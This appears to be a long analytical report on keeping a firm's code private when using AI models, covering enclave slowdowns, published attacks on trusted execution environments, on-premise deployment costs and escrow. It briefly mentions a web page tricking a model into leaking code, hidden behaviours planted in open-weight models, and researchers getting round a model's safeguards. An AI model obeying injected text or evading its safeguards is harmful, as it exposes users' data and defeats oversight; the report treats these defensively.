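Most of the spread in slowdowns probably comes from how much data has to move. Data is in plaintext inside the GPU's private memory, so the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, and the delay comes when data enters or leaves. Suppose one step takes *C* milliseconds of arithmetic and *T* milliseconds of moving data, and encryption makes the moving *k* times slower. The machine then runs at (*C* + *T*) / (*C* + *kT*) of its original speed. With 98 milliseconds of arithmetic, 2 of moving data and a fourfold slowdown, that is 100/106, a loss of about 6 percent. With the same encryption but 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of moving data, it is 100/160, a loss of 37.5 percent.

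This ratio depends on batch size, the number of requests a GPU handles at once. The main processor has to send the GPU instructions at every step, which takes about as long for one request as for fifty, while the arithmetic grows with every request added. A busy service therefore slows down proportionally less than a quiet one, and a benchmark that sends one short question at a time overstates the slowdown for a busy service.

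The B200 results show that software also changes the ratio, since both tests used the same chip. A program written for unprotected machines can make many small transfers because they add almost no overhead there. On a confidential machine, each transfer has to be encrypted. Grouping the transfers together recovers most of the lost performance.

The links between chips add to the traffic. If the hardware cannot encrypt a direct link, a cautious operator has to send the data through the main processor and encrypt it there. Chrapek and colleagues found that the performance loss on Intel machines roughly doubled when they spread a model over two processors. This happened partly because the connection between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and partly because Intel's driver software did not place the data in the memory nearest to the processor that needed it. Their largest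 model, with 70 billion weights, did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two it produced text more slowly than a person reads.

Coding agents may be an unfavourable case for TEEs. Long prompts normally reduce the performance loss because they require more arithmetic, but the provider can load stored results for most of an agent's prompt from its prompt cache. If that cache is in the main processor's memory, every turn replaces arithmetic with a large encrypted transfer. Searching a company's documents is a smaller concern. Chrapek and colleagues ran a complete document-search system, including its database, inside TEEs and lost about 7 percent of performance.

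How much customers pay for this slowdown depends on prices, which OpenAI has yet to set. With an 8 percent loss of throughput, the same work takes about 9 percent more machine time, and with a 63 percent loss it takes 2.7 times as much. If a provider passed on the full increase, Brackwell's $60,000 a year would become about $65,000 in the first case and $162,000 in the second. For large, busy services on the newest chips, the 8 percent loss is the better guide. Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference on several GPUs at once, advertises almost no difference in speed, citing Nvidia. Even a 2.7-fold slowdown is small compared with that of homomorphic encryption, which Chrapek and colleagues describe as up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing.

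## What trusted execution environments do not protect against

A customer of a confidential service no longer has to trust the machine's operator with its plaintext, but it still has to trust several other parties. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how a cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. ("Secure enclave" is another name for a TEE.) Brackwell's pump code is safe in such a service only if everything in this table holds.

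| Brackwell relies on | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's design and signing keys | Prompts sent to any machine that an attacker can pass off as a genuine TEE |
| Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip | Prompts on every machine that still has the flaw |
| The data centre's physical security | Prompts on the machine someone tampers with, or on many more if the intruder extracts a signing key |
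| The program in the TEE and whoever reviewed its code | Every prompt, if the program copies them out |
| Software updates | Every prompt sent after a bad update |
| Monitors and tools outside the TEE | Whatever the service or the agent sends them |

### Attacks on the hardware

A stolen signing key does the most damage because it affects more than one machine. Someone who extracts the key from a genuine processor can sign an attestation that describes any computer as a TEE running the approved program. All of Brackwell's checks would pass, and its software would encrypt the prompt in a form the thief could read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that this key has not leaked.

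Academic researchers have extracted such keys and also forged attestations without them. In four of the six attacks below, they used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Intel SGX protects a single program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the one before it.

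| Attack | Found by | Protection broken | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, limited | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical | Under $1,000 |
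| DDRop (2026) | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts |
| Mior (2026) | ETH Zurich | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the software that starts the server and runs its virtual machines | A graphics card or similar device |
| Skyfall (2026) | ETH Zurich, Google | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | None |

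Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys. Another attack, Battering RAM, could change protected memory as well as read it. KU Leuven researchers had worked on a related attack in 2024, which Intel and AMD fixed in software. The researchers concluded from Battering RAM that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

TEE.fail extended WireTap to the servers that cloud companies now use. CyberInsider reported that TEE.fail allowed full extraction of cryptographic keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail team forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The team also ran a GPU workload outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's attestation. A customer of a confidential AI service could have received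 the same valid-looking proof from an unprotected machine.

These are laboratory results. Flashbots, which makes software for the Ethereum blockchain, replied that TEE.fail had tested a non-production copy of Flashbots' system in a lab, and that the attack did not require Flashbots to change its products.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues lowered the cost of an attack on current servers to $159, not counting research and assembly. On Intel TDX, they could read another customer's virtual machine and leave it running with its attestation unchanged. They could also make their own rogue machine attest that it was running an approved program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the team demonstrated reading a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. Intel's optional stronger mode does not prevent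 the forged attestation.

Intel and AMD treated the 2025 attacks as out of scope. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity protection, against attackers with physical capabilities, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, so firms that track flaws by CVE number would miss these. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for its GPUs.

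Chip makers still appear to exclude physical attacks from what their server processors protect against. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was building in protection against physical attack, but this seems to apply to its Versal programmable chips, not the processors in cloud servers. Buyers may not realize that physical attacks are excluded. RAND's guide for organizations, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a vendor's claim that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access. RAND's report on protecting model weights requires the TEE to withstand physical attacks, which makers of today's server chips do not promise.

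SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile host, so AMD responded to the Mior and Skyfall attacks with fixes. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers used Mior to read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and to make a malicious machine present the attestation of a harmless one. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD's own fixes date from August, but it planned to send server makers the platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers were probably still exposed when the researchers published.

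*Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, but the attacker needs control of the server's start-up code, which a cloud company has. An attestation normally includes the firmware version, so Brackwell's software can refuse servers that lack a fix. However, no update will protect a server from an interposer.

Some information can leak through side channels without anyone breaking the encryption. A side channel is a trace that a computation leaves outside its protected memory, such as its timing or the order in which it uses parts of memory. Researchers built a tool, TDXRay, that lets a host track the memory access patterns of Intel TDX machines in fine detail. AMD's document *TDXRay* treats the techniques as already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Access patterns can sometimes reveal something about the prompt, though they do not contain it. The provider also learns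 the approximate length of each request and when it arrived.

### When the operator is the party to keep out

Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from themselves, but they have physical access to every server they run. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get the brief physical access that DDRop needs: as a data-centre insider, by tampering with parts in transit, or through legal compulsion. SecurityWeek reported a similar list from the researchers who found Battering RAM.

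How much physical attacks matter to Brackwell depends on whom it distrusts. If it fears a curious administrator or a remote intruder, a TEE with current firmware removes most of the risk, because neither has physical access to the machine. An AI developer that rents its servers would need the cloud company's help to plant a device.

If the customer distrusts the cloud company, or a developer that owns its data centres, the TEE is only a deterrent. The company would have to tamper with its own hardware, which takes planning and might involve staff who could disclose it, whereas without a TEE an administrator could read the memory directly. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, judged that TEEs withstand a compromised operating system but fall to cheap physical attacks. That was a fair summary in 2025, but Mior has since shown that a hostile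 host can sometimes defeat a TEE without a physical attack.

A hostile operator would also need Brackwell's requests to reach the machine it had tampered with. On a business service this is easy, because the provider knows which account sent each request and chooses the machine. Apple's Private Cloud Compute makes it harder by passing requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the sender's identity from Apple. Someone who compromises one server sees only the requests that happen to arrive there. Apple also X-rays its circuit boards during manufacture and inspects a sample of servers after installing them. A business service could copy the relays and the hardware checks, but it would need a way to bill customers without knowing who sent each request.

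The law is unsettled on whether a court could make a provider attack its own server to read a prompt. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The Justice Department withdrew its request after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on the order.

Attestation also does not normally show where a machine is or who looks after it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection that carries it, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing and a product from the security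 company Edgeless Systems.

Intel advises customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and suggests that the machines' owners prove which ones are theirs. *Mind the Gap* proposes a protocol that combines the chip maker's assurance with one from the data-centre operator, so that a thief with a stolen signing key and a computer at home could no longer pose as a server at Amazon. The protocol would do little for a customer that distrusts the operator, since the operator supplies one of the two assurances.

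### Code that the customer cannot read

Even with perfect hardware, a program's fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows what the program does. Developers have reasons to keep much of the program secret. Their serving software contains techniques that make a model cheaper to run, and attackers who could read the misuse checks could evade them more easily. The weights are secret too.

Secret weights are the smaller problem, because weights are only numbers that the program multiplies and cannot open a network connection. A developer can add a fingerprint of the weights to the attestation, which lets Brackwell check that the model has not changed but not how it behaves. The weights become a risk when the program gives the model tools. A model with web search could put a line of Brackwell's code into a query, because of its training or because a hostile web page tricked it. Brackwell can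 reduce this risk by running all tools on its own machines, where it can inspect every call.

Secret serving software matters more, because it controls where the prompt goes, and a customer who cannot read the software has to trust the developer's description of it.

*OpenPcc* compares how much outsiders can verify in the main industry designs. Researchers can inspect the server software in Apple's public log, but they cannot rebuild it because Apple has not released enough of the source code and build process. Google and Anthropic had not published even the compiled programs for their designs. Apple also makes the chips and signs their attestations, so those attestations give little assurance to a customer that distrusts Apple. The *OpenPcc* prototype uses Intel and Nvidia hardware, so the companies that sign the attestations do not run the servers, and anyone can rebuild its open code.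 But because it uses Intel TDX, it is exposed to the same physical attacks as TDX.

An operator can add entries to a public log but cannot quietly remove them. If customers' software accepts only logged versions of the operator's software, the operator cannot run a special version for one customer without leaving a record that researchers can examine. A log does not show that a version is harmless, and a harmful one might run for weeks before anyone studied it.

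Outside audits partly fill that gap. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing and rated its lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because changing one instruction could add a back door that outside reviewers would miss. The firm also found that an attacker who extracted a machine's key once could keep impersonating that machine by reusing an old attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed the reuse problem and has made partial progress on the builds. Brackwell would learn more from an audit like this than from a SOC 2 report because the auditors examined the system's code and design, but their findings apply only to the version they reviewed.

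### Updates and data outside the TEE

Waiting until someone has reviewed a new version protects a customer from a bad update, but it delays the fix for a flaw like Mior, which should be installed at once. A small firm like Brackwell will probably let its software accept any version that an auditor or a public log has approved. It must then also trust whoever approves the versions.

A TEE also does not protect copies held elsewhere, such as the transcripts on the engineer's laptop or the agent's posts on the issue tracker. Misuse monitoring needs particular care in a package like OpenAI's Private Intelligence, because the monitor has to decrypt the customer's log. If the monitor runs on an ordinary machine, whoever operates that machine can read the text the TEE was hiding. Meta runs the safety check on its message summaries inside a TEE. Brackwell should ask where its provider runs the monitor.

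### The cryptography underneath

Attestation, the encryption of prompts sent to a TEE, and ordinary TLS connections all depend on public-key cryptography, which is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. The companies reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to them and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US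 standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent, but noted that the companies still recommended a faster move to post-quantum methods.

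Customers cannot tell from the statement whether any confidential service depends on an affected algorithm. The consequences would depend on what the algorithm does. If attackers could forge signatures, they could create false attestations from then on without touching a server. If they could break the method that protects the prompt in transit, they could also read traffic recorded years earlier. That matters to Brackwell, whose method of controlling pumps may still be valuable in ten years.

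Both companies have moved up their own switch to post-quantum methods by several years, to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish critical systems sooner. But they depend on Intel, AMD and Nvidia for the signatures on attestations, and changing those may take new firmware or even new chips. A provider could complete its own switch in 2027 while its servers still signed attestations with an older method, so Brackwell should ask for one date for the provider's own switch and another for the attestation signatures.

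## Running the model on the customer's own machines

Brackwell could also run a model on its own machines instead of sending its pump code to anyone. Vendors offer several ways to do this, under names like "private", "sovereign" and "self-hosted", but the names are a poor guide to what information still leaves its network.

### Four arrangements that vendors call private

| Arrangement | Example | What still leaves the company |
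|---|---|---|
| A dedicated area in a public cloud | Google Cloud Dedicated | Every prompt and output |
| A closed model in the customer's data centre | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Usage measurements, account data and a regular status signal if the server is connected to Google; nothing over a network if it has no outside connection |
| An open-weight model that the customer runs | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nothing, unless the agent's tools or the serving software connect to the internet |
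| A hosted model whose agent runs at the customer | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | Every prompt, including the contents of each file the agent reads |

A dedicated area may be a private network link, a set of reserved machines or a separate region with its own staff. In each case the model runs on someone else's machine, whose operator can read the prompt unless a TEE prevents it. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) describes Google's plan to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners mostly operate. A partner could keep the service running for up to 12 months with no connection to Google, and could refuse Google's updates. Customers or partners can keep the main encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. Google has not given a launch date.

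This would help a European firm that worries about American warrants, because Google would have much less control over the data. It would do less for a firm that worries about leaks, because the partner's machines would still process the plaintext.

The bill does not always show who runs the model, so Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) advises IT teams that buy Claude through Google Cloud to check whether Anthropic or Google operates it. A model sold as "on-premises" can also run in another company's building. Cirrascale, a hosting company, sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud and promises that the customer's data never leaves its own infrastructure, but TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale brings Gemini on premises via Google Distributed Cloud* describes a combination of Google's software and Cirrascale's infrastructure. If the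 server is in Cirrascale's building, Brackwell has given one more company physical access to it.

### Closed models in the customer's data centre

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs in other organizations' buildings. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (August 2025) reported that Gemini was generally available on the air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks. Sambi (2026), who runs the product at Google, says this version is fully disconnected and runs on Google-supplied hardware. A preview of the connected version opened a few days after the August announcement.

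For the connected version, the customer buys a specific Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Under Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for the hardware and Google for the software. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that covers a whole operating system. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes this as protecting both the weights and the prompts. Because the prompts are already in the customer's building, the TEE mainly protects Google's weights from the customer.

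The server also has to keep sending Google proof that its software is unchanged. If the proof stops arriving for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes, according to Google Cloud. Brackwell's model would therefore stop working during any internet outage longer than that, and Google could presumably stop it on purpose.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) indicate that Google collects most of the service's performance measurements through its own monitoring system. Google promises that prompts stay on the customer's network, but Brackwell could not look inside the TEE to check this, even though it owns the server. It could monitor how much data the server sends, because encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume. An upload of several gigabytes, like those from xAI's coding agent, would stand out,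 but a few kilobytes of code among the measurements would not. An air-gapped customer does not have this problem, though it should still destroy old disks before anyone takes them away.

In mid-2026 the connected version offered only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google's faster and cheaper line. It accepted 128,000 tokens at a time, a limit that a long coding session nearly reaches. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October that air-gapped customers could use the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as open models such as Google's Gemma and some from Mistral.

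Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Mistral, a French one, are more willing to ship their models. Cohere built Command A, a 2025 model with 111 billion weights, to run on two GPUs, and sells private deployments on customers' own servers. Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 the same year without publishing its weights, but let business customers run it on their own machines with as few as four GPUs. Neither company makes the most capable models, and both sell to many customers who insist on local control. They would probably lose less than OpenAI would if a copy were stolen, and they would lose more by refusing to ship.

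OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, but it does not appear to let businesses run its strongest models in their own data centres. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model, and its self-hosted product does not move the model onto the customer's machines.

### Government and classified networks

Governments have obtained terms that a pump manufacturer could not. In 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the laboratory then moved the machine to a classified network. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a family of models for agencies that work with classified material. According to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed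 Cloud*, the US government has approved Google's air-gapped cloud for projects classified Secret and Top Secret. SC Media lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among Google's early customers.

Public accounts seldom specify which version of a model runs on a classified network or what the agency uses it for. They do show that developers will place valuable model weights outside their own data centres if the site is secure enough. Los Alamos, for example, has guards and cleared staff, and has protected nuclear weapons designs for eighty years.

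### Keeping the agent and sending the text

Anthropic's Managed Agents is a service for running agents that work unattended on jobs such as fixing broken software builds. A program called the harness calls the model and carries out its requests, and the agent's commands run in an isolated environment called the sandbox. The service also stores the agent's passwords and a history of each session. At first Anthropic ran all of it. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that customers have been able to host the sandbox since May 2026. On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers host the rest too.

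The model is the exception, because Claude still runs outside the customer's network (Pogorelec, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, 2026). The customer can choose whether requests go to Anthropic, to a cloud company that offers Claude, or through the customer's own gateway to one of those (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026).

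If a self-hosted agent repaired Brackwell's failing pump test, the repository as a whole and the session history would stay with Brackwell, but the test file, the timing routine and the error messages would still go to Claude in plaintext. When Anthropic introduced the self-hosted sandboxes, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reported the company's claim that files and repositories never leave the customer's environment. That is true of the stored files, but the contents of any file the agent reads leave in the next prompt.

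*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), based on Anthropic's documentation rather than a test of the beta, describes several details that the announcement omits. Each request sent directly to Anthropic carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, which the customer cannot turn off. They contain no names or content, but Anthropic can use them to see which agent made which request. If a safety classifier declines a request, a different and possibly weaker Claude model may answer it unless the customer has turned this option off, and the customer finds out only by reading the session afterwards.

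Self-hosting fixes two problems. Anthropic's hosted version isn't covered by zero data retention (ZDR) because Anthropic keeps the session transcripts. A customer that hosts the service keeps the transcripts itself, and its ZDR agreement then covers the requests to the model. Passwords are also safer, because a proxy outside the sandbox adds them to a request after the model has written it. Pogorelec warns that this works only for certain connections, so a company should check any other service its agent uses.

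Brackwell would gain less from self-hosting than a bank would, because its coding agent already runs on an engineer's laptop. Self-hosting becomes attractive when agents run all night with access to many internal systems. If Brackwell did self-host, it would have to set its own deletion schedule, since the server, as Vonk notes, never deletes a session because of its age. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A firm whose engineers don't work weekends would need someone on call.

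### Why developers rarely ship their strongest weights

A stolen model is easy to carry. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest recent American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker that the protection should defeat.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
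|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

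A small manufacturer with ordinary IT security probably operates at level 1 or 2. If a developer installed a frontier model at Brackwell, the company's own employees would be the kind of insiders that level 3 is meant to protect against, and a state that wanted the model could target whichever customer had the weakest security. RAND also advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, but shipping the model to a hundred customers would spread copies across many systems that are harder to monitor.

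A developer can try to protect its weights on a customer's machine by encrypting them and releasing them only to a TEE, and Google has shown that a product can work this way. But cheap physical attacks such as DDRop can defeat a TEE, and an on-premise customer always has physical access to the machine. Google's certified server uses Intel processors and DDR5 memory, the kind of system that DDRop attacked. Google registers each machine's identification number and requires constant contact with it, which should make it harder for a counterfeit machine to obtain the weights, but neither measure would obviously stop an owner who tampered with the registered machine. This risk may be part of why Google began with an older, smaller model.

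A developer that ships its weights also loses most of its ability to monitor misuse. It could put a classifier inside the TEE to refuse individual dangerous requests. But on an air-gapped machine, the developer could not see a pattern of attempts over a month, quickly update the classifier when attackers found a way around it, or close the account as it can with a hosted customer. If the machine is connected, the developer keeps some control because it can stop answering the machine's signal.

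The harm from a theft depends partly on how fast other developers catch up. If anyone can download an equally strong model three months later, a stolen copy loses most of its commercial value in that time, and a developer has little reason not to ship last year's model to customers who want it. The newest model earns the most in the months before open-weight models catch up, which is also when any dangerous new capability it has is hardest to get elsewhere. Developers' reluctance to ship a model is therefore easiest to defend for the models that customers want most.

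### How far behind open-weight models are

With open weights, Brackwell would not need any developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability it would give up, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first public closed model to reach the same score and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

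| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to match it | Days behind on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

A firm that ran Kimi in December had roughly the best model anyone could buy in September. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that the labs may have had stronger private models earlier, but Brackwell could not have bought those either.

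The lag also depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If a closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, an open one can manage a task of about seven hours. If the length for closed models doubled every 3.5 months instead, the same lag would make the ratio about 2.4.

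Much of Brackwell's work is shorter than either limit. Mozilla thinks either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. They also warn against using one fixed set of tests for every generation of models, since each test reflects the period in which it was written. Brackwell would notice the difference most in security work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on hacking tasks, and a model that is good at those is also good at finding flaws in a pump controller before an attacker does.

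An open-weight model may be the stronger choice even for a firm that could run a closed one on its premises. For example, the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash came out more than a year before the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What it would cost Brackwell

Suppose Brackwell wants an American model and chooses Ergo. Raschka's model gallery lists it with 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses about 55 billion for each token. All 1.1 trillion still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes.

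The server that Google certifies for Gemini has eight H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in total. Ergo would fit on one with 28 gigabytes to spare, but the spare memory has to hold the intermediate results of every session in progress, and a few engineers with long coding sessions would fill it. So Brackwell buys two servers. The prices below are rounded assumptions based on what such equipment and staff typically cost.

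| Item | Working | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | $400,000 each, used for four years | $200,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 26 kilowatts all year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | $27,000 |
| One engineer to run them | Salary and overheads | $180,000 |
| Total | | $407,000 |

That is nearly seven times the $60,000 that Brackwell pays for a hosted model. Storing each weight in half a byte would let Brackwell use one server, but would make the model slightly less accurate. The total would still be about $294,000, because one server needs nearly as much looking after as two.

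Almost none of these costs depend on use. A company that now spends $60,000 on hosted models would be paying for machines that sit idle most of the time, while one that spends $600,000 might save money if two servers could handle the load. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader, but that is the price of renting it from a provider that can read the prompts. Brackwell's cheapest way to stay private is a much smaller model. One with 27 billion weights fits on a single H200, though it would be further behind than Ergo.

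### The work that comes with the machine

On-premise deployment has one advantage that no provider can match, which is that Brackwell can put its model server behind a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection. Its protection then depends little on what the software tries to send or what anyone has promised. No outside reviewer can open a flagged session, and a court or an investigator who wants the transcripts has to get them from Brackwell.

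But Brackwell now has to do everything the provider used to do, including installing security updates for the operating system, the GPU drivers and the program that serves the model. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organizations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The flaw affected servers that customers ran themselves, but not the version Microsoft hosts. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 machines running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, were reachable from the public internet, though their owners presumably thought of them as private. Many were on home connections.

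The server also collects secrets. Its logs hold every engineer's questions and the attached code, so an intruder in Brackwell's network will find them all in one place. A provider might notice a thief misusing a stolen key, but Brackwell would have to notice this itself on its own server, and it probably has nobody who reads those logs.

Open-weight models are hard to vet, even though their weights are public. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none fully disclosed how its training data was put together, so a customer cannot check what a model learned or whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour in it. The firewall limits the damage by stopping the model from sending anything to the internet. But an agent that can edit the pump software could still put a flaw into it, so people need to review its changes, as they should with a hosted model.

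If the model in the server room is slower and noticeably worse than the one on their phones, some engineers will paste the timing routine into a personal account. The routine will then be outside Brackwell's control, even though the company pays $407,000 a year for the server.

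## Escrow and custody by a third party

A firm that cannot justify buying its own servers, and does not want a provider to hold its data, could put a third company between itself and the provider. The oldest arrangement of this kind is escrow, in which a neutral party holds something and releases it only on agreed conditions. Software companies have used escrow for decades to protect customers if a supplier fails.

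### Software escrow

Suppose a water company runs its pumps on controllers made by Brackwell and worries that Brackwell will go bankrupt. It asks Brackwell to put the control software's source code in escrow. Brackwell is the depositor, the water company is the beneficiary, and a specialist firm called the escrow agent holds the code. All three sign a contract that lists the conditions under which the agent must release the code to the water company.

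Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide by a company that sells the service, lists the usual conditions for release, including the supplier's insolvency, the end of support, a serious breach of contract and a failure to keep the deposit up to date. After a release, the water company could use the code only to maintain its own system. Escode quotes £1,400 to £1,850 a year plus a set-up fee, and from £1,500 to more than £15,000 to test whether the deposit works.

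This protects continuity, the water company's ability to keep its pumps running, but it makes Brackwell's secret slightly less safe because the agent now has a copy of the timing routine. With cloud software, the agent may hold much more. Escode's cloud escrow can include administrator passwords for the supplier's cloud account and regular snapshots of its databases. Thassiane Gossler, a business lawyer at Oziel Law, warns that release clauses often cover more than the customer needs, and that a shared service may contain components the agent cannot properly release to one customer.

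Escrow companies now sell AI escrow. Escode offers to hold a model's weights and the settings needed to rebuild it, which could suit a bank that bought a custom model from a start-up. Codekeeper, another operator, acknowledges on its sales page, *AI escrow*, that customers cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, though they can deposit what they built around it, such as prompts, agents and settings. Prices start at $599 a month, or $7,188 a year, about 12 percent of what Brackwell spends on the model. Brackwell could back up its own prompts for almost nothing, so the service makes more sense for a firm whose supplier holds its prompts.

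### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although the company was solvent and wanted to keep serving them. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, an export control directive arrived on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

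The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed no special capability, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the government let some US organizations, over 100 according to Fortune (2026), use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

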